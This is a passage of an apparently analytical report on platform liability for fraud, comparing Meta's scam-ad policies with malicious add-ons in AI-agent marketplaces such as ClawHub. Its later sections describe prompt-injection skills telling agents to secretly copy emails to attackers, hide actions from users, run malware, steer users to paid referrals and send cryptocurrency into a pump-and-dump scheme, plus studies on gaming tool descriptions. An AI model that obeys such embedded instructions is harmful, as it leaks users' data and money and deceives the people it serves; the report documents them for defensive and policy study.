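Meta began verifying political advertisers in 2018, after Russian groups posed as Americans during the 2016 election campaign. Rob Leathern, who oversaw that work, told Reuters he had expected the company to extend it. Gurley and Allen also thank Leathern as one of their contributing experts, so their account and the Reuters account are not entirely independent.

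Meta's staff wrote in November 2024 that "know your customer" policies were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". They believed the company could start verifying all advertisers in any country in less than six weeks. They estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta would also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue because it would have to block some advertisers. At 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8% is about $7.9 billion a year.

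Verifying advertisers in one country costs Meta much less than verifying them everywhere, because Meta recovers a good part of the lost revenue by showing the same ads in other countries. It could not do this if every country required verification. Because the ads move, country-by-country rules also do little for the rest of the world. In the removal rule, R is small when the platform has to turn an advertiser away from only one of its markets.

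The documents describe Meta's position on verification as "reactive only". Meta planned to offer regulators voluntary checks a year before an expected law, extend them to "new and risky" advertisers six months later, and ask for more time if the law passed anyway. Stone disputed that Meta tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

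In late 2024, staff proposed that Meta announce a goal of verifying all advertisers, partly because moving first would let it set its own timetable and definitions. The company planned an announcement for the first half of 2025, but postponed and then cancelled it for reasons not given in the documents.

Meta has since partly changed course and now aims to get 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers (Meta, 2026). Their share was 55% in 2024 and had reached 70% when the company announced the target. Meta says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But 10% of its current revenue is about $20 billion, more than its staff estimated it made from all ads for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods in 2024. The target will reduce fraud only if Meta can reliably identify low-risk advertisers. In 2022, a Meta analysis found that 70% of newly active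 advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products.

### Rules for online sellers and penalties between companies

The US INFORM Consumers Act, in effect since June 2023, already requires online shopping sites to collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact information of high-volume sellers. A seller is high-volume if, in any 12-month period within the past two years, it made at least 200 sales of new goods worth $5,000 or more in total. High-volume sellers with more than $20,000 in annual revenue on the site generally have to show buyers their name and contact details. The site must suspend sellers who fail to provide the required information, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the law.

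The thresholds exempt people who sell a few things from home. Applied to ads, they would also exempt most fraudsters, who can defraud people and abandon an account long before making 200 sales. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees said illegal sellers want a thousand well-targeted views in ten minutes, after which they disappear.

Article 30 of the Digital Services Act has no such threshold for sellers, although it exempts small platforms. Before a business can sell to EU consumers through an online marketplace, the marketplace must obtain the business's name, address, payment account, any trade register number and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. It must then make best efforts to check that the information is reliable, for example against public registers. Buyers can see some of these details, including the seller's name, so they can identify whom to pursue if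 they are cheated.

Both laws apply where the sale takes place on the platform. They normally don't cover a social network that shows an ad for an outside shop, even though the buyer may find it just as hard to trace the seller.

Companies can also punish one another without any law. Gurley and Allen mention that in 2014 the ad exchange AppNexus dropped a third of its customers over suspected fraud. An exchange can do this quickly and without proving a case in court. It is harder to act when the fraud comes through a large reseller, because a website that cannot single out the customer responsible may have to block the whole reseller and lose the revenue from the reseller's honest customers too. Interviewees said that platforms should hold resellers to the same standard as other customers, but that companies differ on how much fraud justifies such a loss.

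Payment companies impose a more regular penalty. When a customer disputes a card purchase, the shop may have to return the money and pay a fee, which gives it a reason to deliver what it advertised. The platform that showed the ad pays nothing, because the dispute is with the shop. The EU's payments regulation would create a limited equivalent by letting a bank pass the cost of a refund on to a platform that had ignored a warning.

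## Malicious add-ons found in agent marketplaces

A malicious ad can infect a computer only by exploiting a browser flaw or persuading the reader to install something. Attackers can do this more easily with a malicious skill, because the user has already installed it and the agent that loads it can often read files and run programs.

### What happens when an agent loads a skill

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report, and the description of an installed skill mentions email. The agent adds the skill's main file to the model's context, the text the model works from, which also contains the user's request. The model cannot reliably distinguish passages that serve the user from those that serve someone else.

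*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a real email skill that exploited this. Its text told the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an attacker, without asking the user or mentioning it. A skill for the messaging service Slack told the agent not to use its tool for asking the user questions. These instructions are ordinary English, so a program that looks for known malware won't recognise them.

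The agent may then run the skill's scripts, which have the same permissions as the agent. A calculator skill included a script that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. In another case, someone copied a legitimate 484-line PowerPoint skill and added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker.

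A skill can also fetch outside content each time it runs, and whoever controls that content can change it after the skill has passed review. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that attackers on ClawHub kept commands on public text-sharing sites so they could switch to new malware without editing the listed skill. One skill author used the same method to steer users towards financial products that paid hidden commissions.

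In a June 2026 test, the security firm AIR built a harmless skill that linked to further instructions, placed it in popular marketplaces and advertised it (Hoppe 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). After the skill had passed every check, AIR replaced the linked instructions. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents (Constantin 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

Deleting a skill doesn't always end the attack. Some ClawHub skills set up scheduled tasks that kept contacting the attacker's server afterwards. Others can write instructions into the file where an agent keeps its long-term memory, and ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that these instructions may survive indefinitely.

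Liu, Chen and colleagues catalogued 632 flaws in 157 malicious skills. They found 84% of the flaws in the skills' main text files and less than 9% in program files. Only a third of the flaws were attempts to manipulate the agent through instructions, though, so at least half of all the flaws must have been something else in the text files, such as a command to download and run a program. Of the 157 skills, 110 ran code from elsewhere without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 tried to override the instructions without running code from elsewhere, and 8 did both.

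### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could list a skill on ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this was the only restriction, so a banned author could return after a week with a new account, or at once with a spare one.

*Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. The skill posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site for betting on future events. A few more followed over the next two days, and mass uploads began on 31 January. OpenSourceMalware, a team that hunts for malicious open-source packages, soon linked 386 skills to seven accounts. One account had uploaded 354 of them, including 28 versions of an "auto-updater" that differed mainly in the random letters at the end of their names.

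On 1 February Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent did much of the work, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked its findings. The audit found 341 malicious skills, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. The malicious skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's to catch users who mistyped it.

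A typical skill in the campaign had long, professional-looking documentation with a "prerequisites" section. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, and the page included the password. The attackers used a password because antivirus scanners cannot inspect a locked archive. The archive contained a program that recorded keystrokes.

Mac users got a command to paste into the Terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The program copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, the keys that programmers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

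The six malicious skills outside the campaign were more varied. Two searched Polymarket as advertised, but a command around line 180 of the program gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and stole the file where OpenClaw kept its passwords for other services.

Accounts differ on whether the campaign deceived people or their agents. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the Chinese security company Antiy describes a campaign that tricked people into following the setup instructions themselves. Antiy thinks it worked because people who use AI tools are accustomed to complicated installations. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* instead describes skills containing instructions for the agent to download and run the files.

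Both people and agents probably followed the instructions, since either can act on the same text. But the instructions in Koi's example are clearly meant for a person, who must visit a page, copy a script and paste it. In that respect, the campaign resembled the ads for a fake early version of Sora, whose victims also installed the malware themselves.

### How ClawHub's operator responded

OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times by email and on social media. When Steinberger eventually replied, the team took his answer to mean that he would not remove the skills, most of which were still available. On 3 February the project announced that it had removed them by hand.

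Attackers returned quickly after ClawHub removed a malicious skill. The security company Snyk (2026) found a fake "clawhub" skill with 7,743 downloads on 2 February. ClawHub removed it the next day, but Snyk found a renamed version on the site later that day. On 5 February, Antiy could still reach 60 malicious packages uploaded by a different account, with 14,285 downloads in total.

Steinberger also added a button for reporting skills. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it, and each user could have up to 20 reports open at a time. This was a weak defence against large numbers of copies, because hiding all 354 skills from the main account at once would have required 1,416 reports from at least 71 people.

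The following week, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported a stronger measure. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would check every skill published on ClawHub, and ClawHub would block any flagged as malicious. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", and Unit 42 later found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One used the same attacker's server as the January skills, more than three months after researchers had published its address.

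Nobody has published a count of the people whose computers the campaign infected. Download figures are a poor substitute because one person may download a skill several times, and many of the skills did nothing until the user followed their setup instructions.

The usual excuses for an ad exchange hardly apply to ClawHub in this campaign. ClawHub stored the skills' text itself, with no resellers in between, and the malicious command was often visible in the first paragraph. OpenSourceMalware's team found its first example within minutes. An automatic limit on uploads from new accounts would probably have stopped most of the 386 skills, since one account had posted hundreds within days. In the operator's favour, only five days passed between the first malicious skill and Koi's report, whereas the ad campaign that Li and colleagues traced in 2011 lasted months.

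### Add-ons that turn malicious after a clean start

The tool server postmark-mcp let agents send email through a service called Postmark. An unknown developer, unconnected with Postmark, released 15 versions that worked as described. In September 2025, Koi reported that version 1.0.16 contained an extra line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Reading an earlier version carefully before installing it would not have protected users from this change.

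This developer used a line of code to commit the same theft as the email skill that Liu, Chen and colleagues found, which used a few sentences of English. Agents' emails can contain invoices, contracts and password-reset links. Anyone who inspected one of the first 15 versions would have had good reason to trust it, and would have needed to inspect every update to notice the change.

A larger campaign in mid-2026 worked the same way. Attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh, a catalogue run by the cloud company Vercel, and gave the copies similar names. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the copies did nothing harmful at first. After many people had installed them, the attackers added instructions to collect passwords and keys for cloud services, databases and code repositories, and to send them to the attackers' server.

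Security researchers at Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August, while looking for malware to present at a conference. The copies had appeared among the catalogue's trending skills on 11 July and again later that month. The catalogue's counter showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole group, including repeat installs, so the number of people affected is unknown and could be far smaller.

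A high install count helped the attackers because users, and possibly automated ranking systems, took past popularity as a sign of safety. A fraudster who hijacks an advertising account with a genuine history benefits in the same way. Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty listings that someone seemed to have reserved for later attacks. An operator that checks a skill only when its author first lists it would find nothing wrong with an empty listing.

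Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs reported, but people who had installed them still had to delete their own copies.

### Two large studies of the same catalogues

Two studies done a month apart examined skills from the same two community sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues found a vulnerability in 26.1% of skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed malicious behaviour in 0.16%.

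Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills in December 2025. After removing duplicates, very short entries, non-English skills and skills whose code had disappeared, they had 31,132 left. Their software searched these for 14 patterns, using fixed rules and AI models that classify text. The patterns included hidden instructions and code that sends data to outsiders, as well as milder problems such as asking for more access than the skill needs.

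The researchers say their software cannot distinguish between code meant to do harm, careless code, and code that could be dangerous in the wrong circumstances. It flagged a "vulnerability" in two-thirds of the skills for security testing, largely because testing a system's defences involves doing suspicious things to it.

The figure is high because the definition is broad, not because of mistakes by the software. In a hand-labelled test, 86.7% of the skills the software flagged were flagged correctly, and it caught 82.5% of those it should have flagged. If those rates held for the whole collection, the wrong flags and the misses would nearly cancel out, and the true share would be about 27%.

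The researchers said that 5.2% of the skills had patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This figure is harder to accept because it is more than 30 times the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed on the same sites a month later.

Liu, Chen and colleagues started with 98,380 skills in January 2026 and narrowed them down in stages:

1. **Search for suspicious patterns.** Fixed rules and an AI model picked out 4,287 skills.
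2. **Run the suspects.** The researchers ran each one for up to 60 seconds at a time in an isolated environment, with fake passwords as bait, and recorded what it did. In this test, 762 skills did something suspicious.
3. **Review by hand.** Two researchers examined all 762 independently and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools, such as password managers.

This method rarely flags a harmless skill as malicious, but it misses some malicious ones. When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the suspected skills they had not confirmed, they found that 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If that share held across all the unconfirmed suspects, there would be about 80 more malicious skills, and the rate of malicious skills would rise to 0.24%.

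A bigger uncertainty is that 93% of the rechecked skills contained code that waits for a trigger and did not run during the test. Such code can be innocent, but if all of it were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%. The first stage may also have missed attacks that matched none of its patterns.

One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each impersonated a different brand, in fields from finance to health care, but all shared 26 identical lines. In those lines, the actor assured users that the skill never transmitted their passwords, but also had it install a program from the actor's server. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that simply comparing new skills with one another could have caught the whole set with almost no effort.

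The researchers reported all 157 skills, and the sites eventually removed or delisted every one. The researchers treat this as independent confirmation of their verdicts, but it is fairly weak confirmation, because a site that receives a detailed malware report has little reason to defend the skill. The removals do show that the sites would act once someone else had identified the malicious skills, which had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

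### Why the published rates differ

Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. Antiy searched ClawHub's history and counted 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February. ESET examined about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and flagged more than 3,000 as malicious and about 25,000 as suspicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

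Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), lists 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. Snyk's February headline had a much larger figure, "1467 Malicious Payloads", which probably counts skills that a scanner flagged for any reason, since 1,467 is about 37% of 3,984 and the headline also mentions prompt injection in 36% of skills.

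| Source | Catalogue and date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Two community sites, December 2025 | Skills with any vulnerability | 26.1% of 31,132 |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills, first weeks | Skills with malicious payloads | About 17% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 1 February 2026 | Malicious skills among all those listed | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
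| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Malicious skills found so far | 824, with over 10,700 listed (under 8%) |
| Antiy | ClawHub, up to 5 February 2026 | Malicious packages ever listed | 1,184 |
| Snyk | Major marketplaces, early 2026 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76 in 3,984 skills (at most 1.9%) |
| ESET | Agent marketplaces, first half of 2026 | Skills flagged as malicious | Over 3,000 of about 900,000 (0.3%) |
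| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Two community sites, January 2026 | Skills confirmed as malicious | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |

Most of the gap between 12% and 0.16% comes from a single campaign that hit a small catalogue. Without the 335 skills in that campaign, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Liu, Chen and colleagues' rate would also fall, to 0.07%, without the actor who made 85 of the 157 malicious skills they found. A rate from early February 2026 therefore mainly reflects how active one group of attackers had been that week, and is little help in estimating the risk of a skill from another catalogue.

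Timing and removals explain the totals above 1,000. Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already deleted, and two accounts had uploaded 90% of them. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 by the 3,498 skills then left on the site doesn't give a valid malicious share (34%), because most of the malicious packages were no longer among the 3,498. Koi's second figure, 824, may have a milder form of the same problem. It seems to be a running total, so some of those skills had probably been removed by the time the catalogue passed 10,700.

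The remaining differences depend on what counts as malicious. The 26.1% figure includes carelessly written skills, so it does not show that a quarter of skills are designed to harm users. It is still relevant to liability, because attackers can exploit carelessly written skills, and an operator might reasonably owe users some protection against these as well as malicious ones.

The problem continued in the second half of 2026, but the figures don't show whether the rate rose. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported research by the security company Acronis. In October, VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills that people had submitted to it and described malicious ones that hide their instructions from reviewers, much as malvertisers do with cloaking (*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*). Submitted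 files are likely to include a higher proportion of suspicious skills than an ordinary catalogue, so even a precise rate from them would not apply to ClawHub or skills.sh.

When Liu, Chen and colleagues looked at the catalogues again later in 2026, they found about 1.24 million skills, 12.6 times as many as in January. At the January rate, roughly 2,000 of these would be malicious. The number of malicious skills and the work of finding them can therefore rise steeply even if skill authors are no more dishonest than before.

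All these rates give every skill equal weight, whether one person installed it or a million did. The 2014 study of malicious ads had the same limitation. A better measure for users would be the share of installs that involve a malicious skill. That share could be well below 0.16% if most people keep to a few well-known skills. It could be far above 0.16% when attackers reach the top of the rankings, as they did on ClawHub in February and on skills.sh in July.

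## How agent marketplaces make money and how agents choose add-ons

Meta earned money from every scam ad it kept running. ClawHub's operator had no such financial reason to keep a skill that stole passwords, because authors paid nothing to list their skills. Most add-on catalogues still charge authors little or nothing, but some of the companies that run them sell ads or take commissions elsewhere in their business, and OpenAI has reserved the right to charge authors later.

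### Who pays whom

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) mention only "minor charges" for verification and paperwork, but let the company introduce fees for submission and publication. An app can send users to its developer's website to pay, in which case OpenAI doesn't handle the money. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Build with the Apps SDK* still said that details on how developers could earn money would come later.

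OpenAI earns money from shopping and ads in ChatGPT. In early 2026 it began charging merchants 4% of purchases made inside the chatbot, according to Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales*. It launched ads in February. By December, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The higher figure follows Cyber Monday, so it probably overstates revenue in a normal year.

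Anthropic promises that its directory of tool servers, which it calls connectors, is "not pay-to-play and never will be", although submitting an add-on requires a paid Claude plan. Anthropic bars add-ons that serve ads or paid product placements, and in *Claude is a space to think* it pledged to keep Claude free of ads too. It also runs a separate marketplace where businesses can spend part of their Anthropic budget on other companies' software. It took no commission there when the marketplace opened in March 2026 (The Next Web's *Anthropic launches marketplace for Claude-powered software*), but presumably still benefits because that software runs on Claude.

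Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened a section for AI agents and tools in its software marketplace in July 2025 (AWS, 2025). AWS charges sellers a percentage of each contract's pre-tax value and deducts this fee before paying them. *AWS Marketplace Fees in 2026* (Aggarwal, 2026) gives a range from 1.5% on a large private deal to 20% on a server product, with 3% the commonly quoted rate for online software. AWS earns no commission on a free add-on, but it may still earn money if the customer runs the add-on on AWS's computers.

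| Catalogue | What authors pay | What else the operator earns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin directory | Minor charges at most, with fees possible later | Subscriptions, ads and, in early 2026, a share of some purchases |
| Claude directory | No listing fee, but a paid Claude plan | Subscriptions and charges for using the model |
| MCP Registry | Nothing | No known income from listings |
| ClawHub, January 2026 | Nothing | No known income from listings |
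| AWS Marketplace | 1.5% to 20% of each sale | Charges for cloud computing |

### Which payments would reward keeping a suspect

Under the removal rule, removing a suspect pays when the probability of fraud exceeds R/(sH). Suppose a fraudster sells a worthless add-on and the operator takes a fraction k of the price. The buyers lose what they paid, so H is the price and R is k times the price. The price cancels out, and removal pays when

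p > k/s.

With the 10.5% liability share from the advertising example, the operator's threshold depends on its commission as follows:

| Commission | Probability of fraud above which removal pays |
|---|---|
| None | Any suspicion is enough |
| 3%, a common AWS rate | 29% |
| 4%, OpenAI's fee on purchases in ChatGPT | 38% |
| 10%, equivalent to the advertising example | 95% |
| 20%, the top AWS rate | Removal never pays |

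These thresholds apply to add-ons that are merely worthless. If each $100 sale also led to $900 in stolen money, H would be ten times as large, and the threshold would be 19% even with a 20% commission. Commissions therefore give an operator more reason to tolerate useless or overpriced add-ons than malware. AWS's real liability share may also be higher than 10.5%, since its customers include companies with lawyers and it holds the buyer's money before paying the seller.

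Paid ranking would be more dangerous than a modest commission. If authors bid for the top position, whoever makes the most from each user would tend to win, and a thief who empties cryptocurrency wallets can afford to outbid an honest developer. The operator could then earn as much from that thief as an ad platform would. OpenAI's terms don't guarantee authors any particular ranking in the directory or in ChatGPT's suggestions, but unlike Anthropic's promise, they don't rule out selling one.

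A free registry loses no revenue when it removes an add-on, so the rule predicts that it will act on the slightest suspicion. ClawHub didn't, even after OpenSourceMalware reported hundreds of skills. The rule assumes that somebody has already estimated the probability of fraud, but a free registry has no income to pay for that work.

Suppose 0.16% of new skills are malicious, the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues found. Suppose also that each skill has ten users who would each lose $1,000 if it were malicious (both figures are illustrative). The expected harm from an unchecked skill is then $16. Society should be willing to spend up to $16 per skill on a check that catches every malicious one, but an operator liable for 10% of the harm would spend at most $1.60, and one with no liability would spend nothing.

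An operator may also want its catalogue to grow, even if it earns nothing per listing, because a large catalogue attracts users to its other products. Strict review can slow that growth. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had just over 300 app integrations by the end of March 2026. ClawHub had passed 10,700 skills by mid-February. Review is only one reason for the gap. Bloomberg also reports that partner companies limited what their own apps could do.

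OpenAI's advertising business comes closest to recreating Meta's motive. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that it had 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 in October. Some of that rise may come from a change in counting, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* counts everyone who has run a campaign since the launch. Still, a company that adds tens of thousands of advertisers within two months has to check many it knows little about. OpenAI also depends on subscriptions, so a scam that drives away a paying user may cost it more than it would cost Meta.

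The ads that companies buy in ChatGPT appear beside its answers. They are separate from add-ons, which can supply part of an answer. A language model reads the conversation and picks possible ads, but a different system writes the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). An auction then helps decide which ad appears (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026).

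### How an agent picks an add-on

An add-on may reach the agent when the user installs it from a catalogue or when the assistant suggests it. Shipper (2026) reports in *Vibe Check* that OpenAI announced automatic recommendations of add-ons during conversations in September 2026. OpenAI's earlier *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* said that apps that "resonate with users" might be featured more prominently or recommended.

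The model then chooses among the tools available to it. Under MCP and similar standards, it receives each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, all written by the tool's author. It doesn't automatically receive reviews, complaints or the author's record, so it has only the author's word for a claim such as "trusted by 100,000 users".

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording of a tool's description affects whether a model chooses it. They took 258 requests from a standard benchmark, each with one tool that could fulfil it, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They ran each request twice, reversing the order of the tools, and counted how often the model called each tool with correct inputs.

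| What differed between the tools | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order: first tool vs second | 80.2% vs 13.6% | 76.7% vs 0% |
| Claims to be the most effective and asks for use whenever possible | 78.3% vs 10.5% | 66.9% vs 8.5% |
| Claims active maintenance | 79.7% vs 18.6% | 47.7% vs 27.1% |
| Claims Google developed it | 66.7% vs 46.5% | 37.4% vs 37.6% |
| Claims more than 100,000 users | 57.9% vs 45.0% | 38.2% vs 37.8% |
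| Includes an example of use | 47.3% vs 41.9% | 46.7% vs 29.3% |

Every row except the first lists the edited tool's figure first. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because a model may call both tools. Both models used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original when several edits were combined. The boastful sentence in the second row also worked across a wider set of ten models, where the edited tool averaged 81.8% and the original 7.3%.

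GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to the mere presence of a popularity claim. It used the edited tool about as often whether the description claimed 10,000 users, 100,000 or 10 million. The claims were made up for the test, and the model could not check them.

Wording probably matters less in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. The tools were identical, so a small cue could decide the model's choice. An agent choosing between a good weather tool and a poor one might pay more attention to how well each works. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

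*BiasBusters* (2025) supports the first of these cautions. It found that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the user's request. But a dishonest author can write a matching description too. When the researchers scrambled the description of the most popular tool, about 42% of Gemini's choices shifted between tools on average, but the same kind of edit could reverse a preference in one case and barely change it in another. An author therefore can't be sure a trick will work.

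Training can also shape these preferences. In another *BiasBusters* experiment, a model that had seen extra text about one tool during training later chose that tool more often, though never more than half the time. An add-on's author might therefore gain some advantage by filling the web with material about it before a company trains its next model.

Attackers can use a language model to rewrite a tool's name and description so that agents choose it more often, as *ToolTweak* (2025) shows. The researchers told the model to use factual-sounding claims that are hard to remove without changing what the tool appears to do. As a defence, they had the agent's own model paraphrase descriptions neutrally before choosing a tool. Paraphrasing can remove the word "best", but it is less likely to remove a false claim that a tool searches twelve databases, because that looks like useful information.

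### Better wording instead of a higher bid

A good description helps an add-on get chosen, roughly as a high bid helps an ad get shown, although the add-on's author pays nothing for it and the operator earns nothing from it. The operator therefore has no auction revenue to protect, but it also can't discourage a suspected scammer by charging more for placement, as Meta did with penalty bids.

Because tool authors can exaggerate freely, honest authors are under pressure to do the same. In Faghih and colleagues' ten-model test, tools with plain descriptions got 18.3% of correct uses, while competing tools whose descriptions combined several edits got 56.3%. When tools with the combined edits competed against tools with only a boastful sentence added, the split was nearly even, at 38.3% to 36.8%. If every author exaggerates, the advantage mostly disappears, but an author who stops loses users.

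Anthropic rejects descriptions that promote products or interfere with the use of other tools. That should exclude the boastful sentence, but a claim of active maintenance might pass as fact. Such a claim made GPT-4.1 use a tool more than four times as often as its rival. A rule about tone therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved unless someone also checks whether the claims are true.

The operator or agent developer controls a tool's position in the list, unlike the wording of its description. In the test with identical tools, GPT-4.1 used the tool listed first nearly six times as often as the one listed second. Selling first place would be very similar to selling an ad slot, and the user might never know about the sale. Listing equivalent tools in random order would remove the advantage with almost no effort.

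### A biased adviser and a token scheme

Two skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub in 2026 made money from agents' choices without conventional malware. The first, money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the skill first downloaded a list of about 60 products from its author's website. Every product had a referral link that identified the author to the seller so the author could collect a commission, and the skill included an instruction for the agent to always use those links.

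Money-radar's author could change the list at any time, such as to favour whichever bank paid the most that week. People who see an ordinary referral link on a website can wonder why it is there, but Money-radar's links appeared within what looked like the agent's own financial advice.

Unit 42 bases its case on the bias built into the advice, the author's hidden control over it, and the website's earlier role in attacks that tamper with text people copy and paste. It does not show that the recommended products were bad, and referral links are common and often legitimate. In effect, the author ran an advertising business inside other people's agents, with sellers paying the author and ClawHub getting no share. An assistant without ads of its own can therefore still deliver paid recommendations through an add-on.

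The second skill, letssendit, told agents to send cryptocurrency to a wallet that the skill's operator controlled, to jointly buy a new token called SENDIT, whose price rose with each purchase. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy first, at the lowest price, before allocating tokens to the agents. The token would then go on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated buying for genuine demand and push the price up further. The operator could then sell at a profit and leave the later buyers with the losses.

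Unit 42 describes this as a pump-and-dump scheme, the same kind of fraud as in the fake Subramanian ad. The scammers in *Bouck* had to persuade each victim through ads and chat groups, whereas Letssendit needed only agents that had wallet access and followed the skill's instructions. Unit 42 doesn't report how many agents joined or how much anyone lost, so the skill is better evidence that such a fraud can work than that it has done much damage.

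The larger companies already forbid letssendit's method. OpenAI's terms bar apps from carrying out cryptocurrency transfers or investment transactions through its services, and Anthropic's policy excludes software that moves money for users. These bans have a real drawback, because they also exclude legitimate payment tools, but they let a reviewer reject an add-on for what it does without having to prove fraud.

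### Where the comparison with ads breaks down

An add-on can do more damage than an ad because it can use the agent's access. If the harm in the advertising example were $10,000 instead of $1,000 and everything else stayed the same, society's threshold for removal would fall from 13% to about 1.5%. A marketplace should therefore remove or suspend add-ons on much weaker evidence than an ad platform would need, as long as honest authors can get a quick second review.

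An ad also has to win a new auction each time it appears, so the platform gets repeated chances to stop it. A marketplace doesn't get those chances with a skill already stored on the user's computer. Remote tools are more like ads, because an assistant such as ChatGPT can refuse to connect to them.

The largest difference from advertising may be that software often makes the choice with nobody watching. An agent may choose a tool, follow its instructions and finish the task before the user sees anything, whereas a person who sees an ad for returns of 10% a week can dismiss it, ask a friend or notice the word "sponsored". Human readers also vary more in what they believe. Many agents run on the same few models, so a sentence that misleads one agent may mislead thousands.

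This uniformity could also help a marketplace operator. Before listing an add-on, the operator could test its description against those of rival tools thousands of times to see whether agents choose it because of its wording alone. Ad platforms can't test an ad on their readers that way. A marketplace also has more time to decide, since it can hold a new skill for a day with little harm to anyone, while an ad exchange must decide as a page loads.

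## Vetting add-ons before and after they are listed

ClawHub now keeps each new release out of search results and downloads until automated security checks finish, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. It doesn't publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out. In January 2026, the only barrier to publishing was the age of the author's GitHub account.

Holding back a release helps only if the checks can distinguish good add-ons from bad ones. They often can't, so a marketplace also needs controls on who lists an add-on, how it changes after listing and what it can do on a user's computer.

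### Author identity

Identity checks make it harder for banned authors to return under a new name, as malvertisers did by opening an account with another buying platform. ClawHub's checks are still light. According to a user-written guide on ClawHub, an author's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old, up from a week in January. An attacker can get around this by keeping spare accounts until they are old enough.

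The rules protect names better than they identify people. Only someone with access to OpenClaw's own account can publish a plugin whose name starts with "@openclaw". An attacker can't use that exact name but could still try a lookalike, as the ad attackers of 2011 did. ClawHub also rejects topic labels such as "official", "trusted" and "verified", so authors can't use them to endorse their own plugins.

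A plugin's owner can also link it to a code repository, and ClawHub will then accept some releases from there without a stored access key. This helps protect the plugin by leaving one less key to steal, much as extra login security helps protect advertising accounts.

In Meta's tests, verifying advertisers cut scam ads by at most 29%. A marketplace should probably expect verification to have a similarly partial effect, and many attackers will still reach the scanners.

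### Five skills that passed the scanners

After the January campaign, ClawHub added VirusTotal and its own review system, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that anyone could download.

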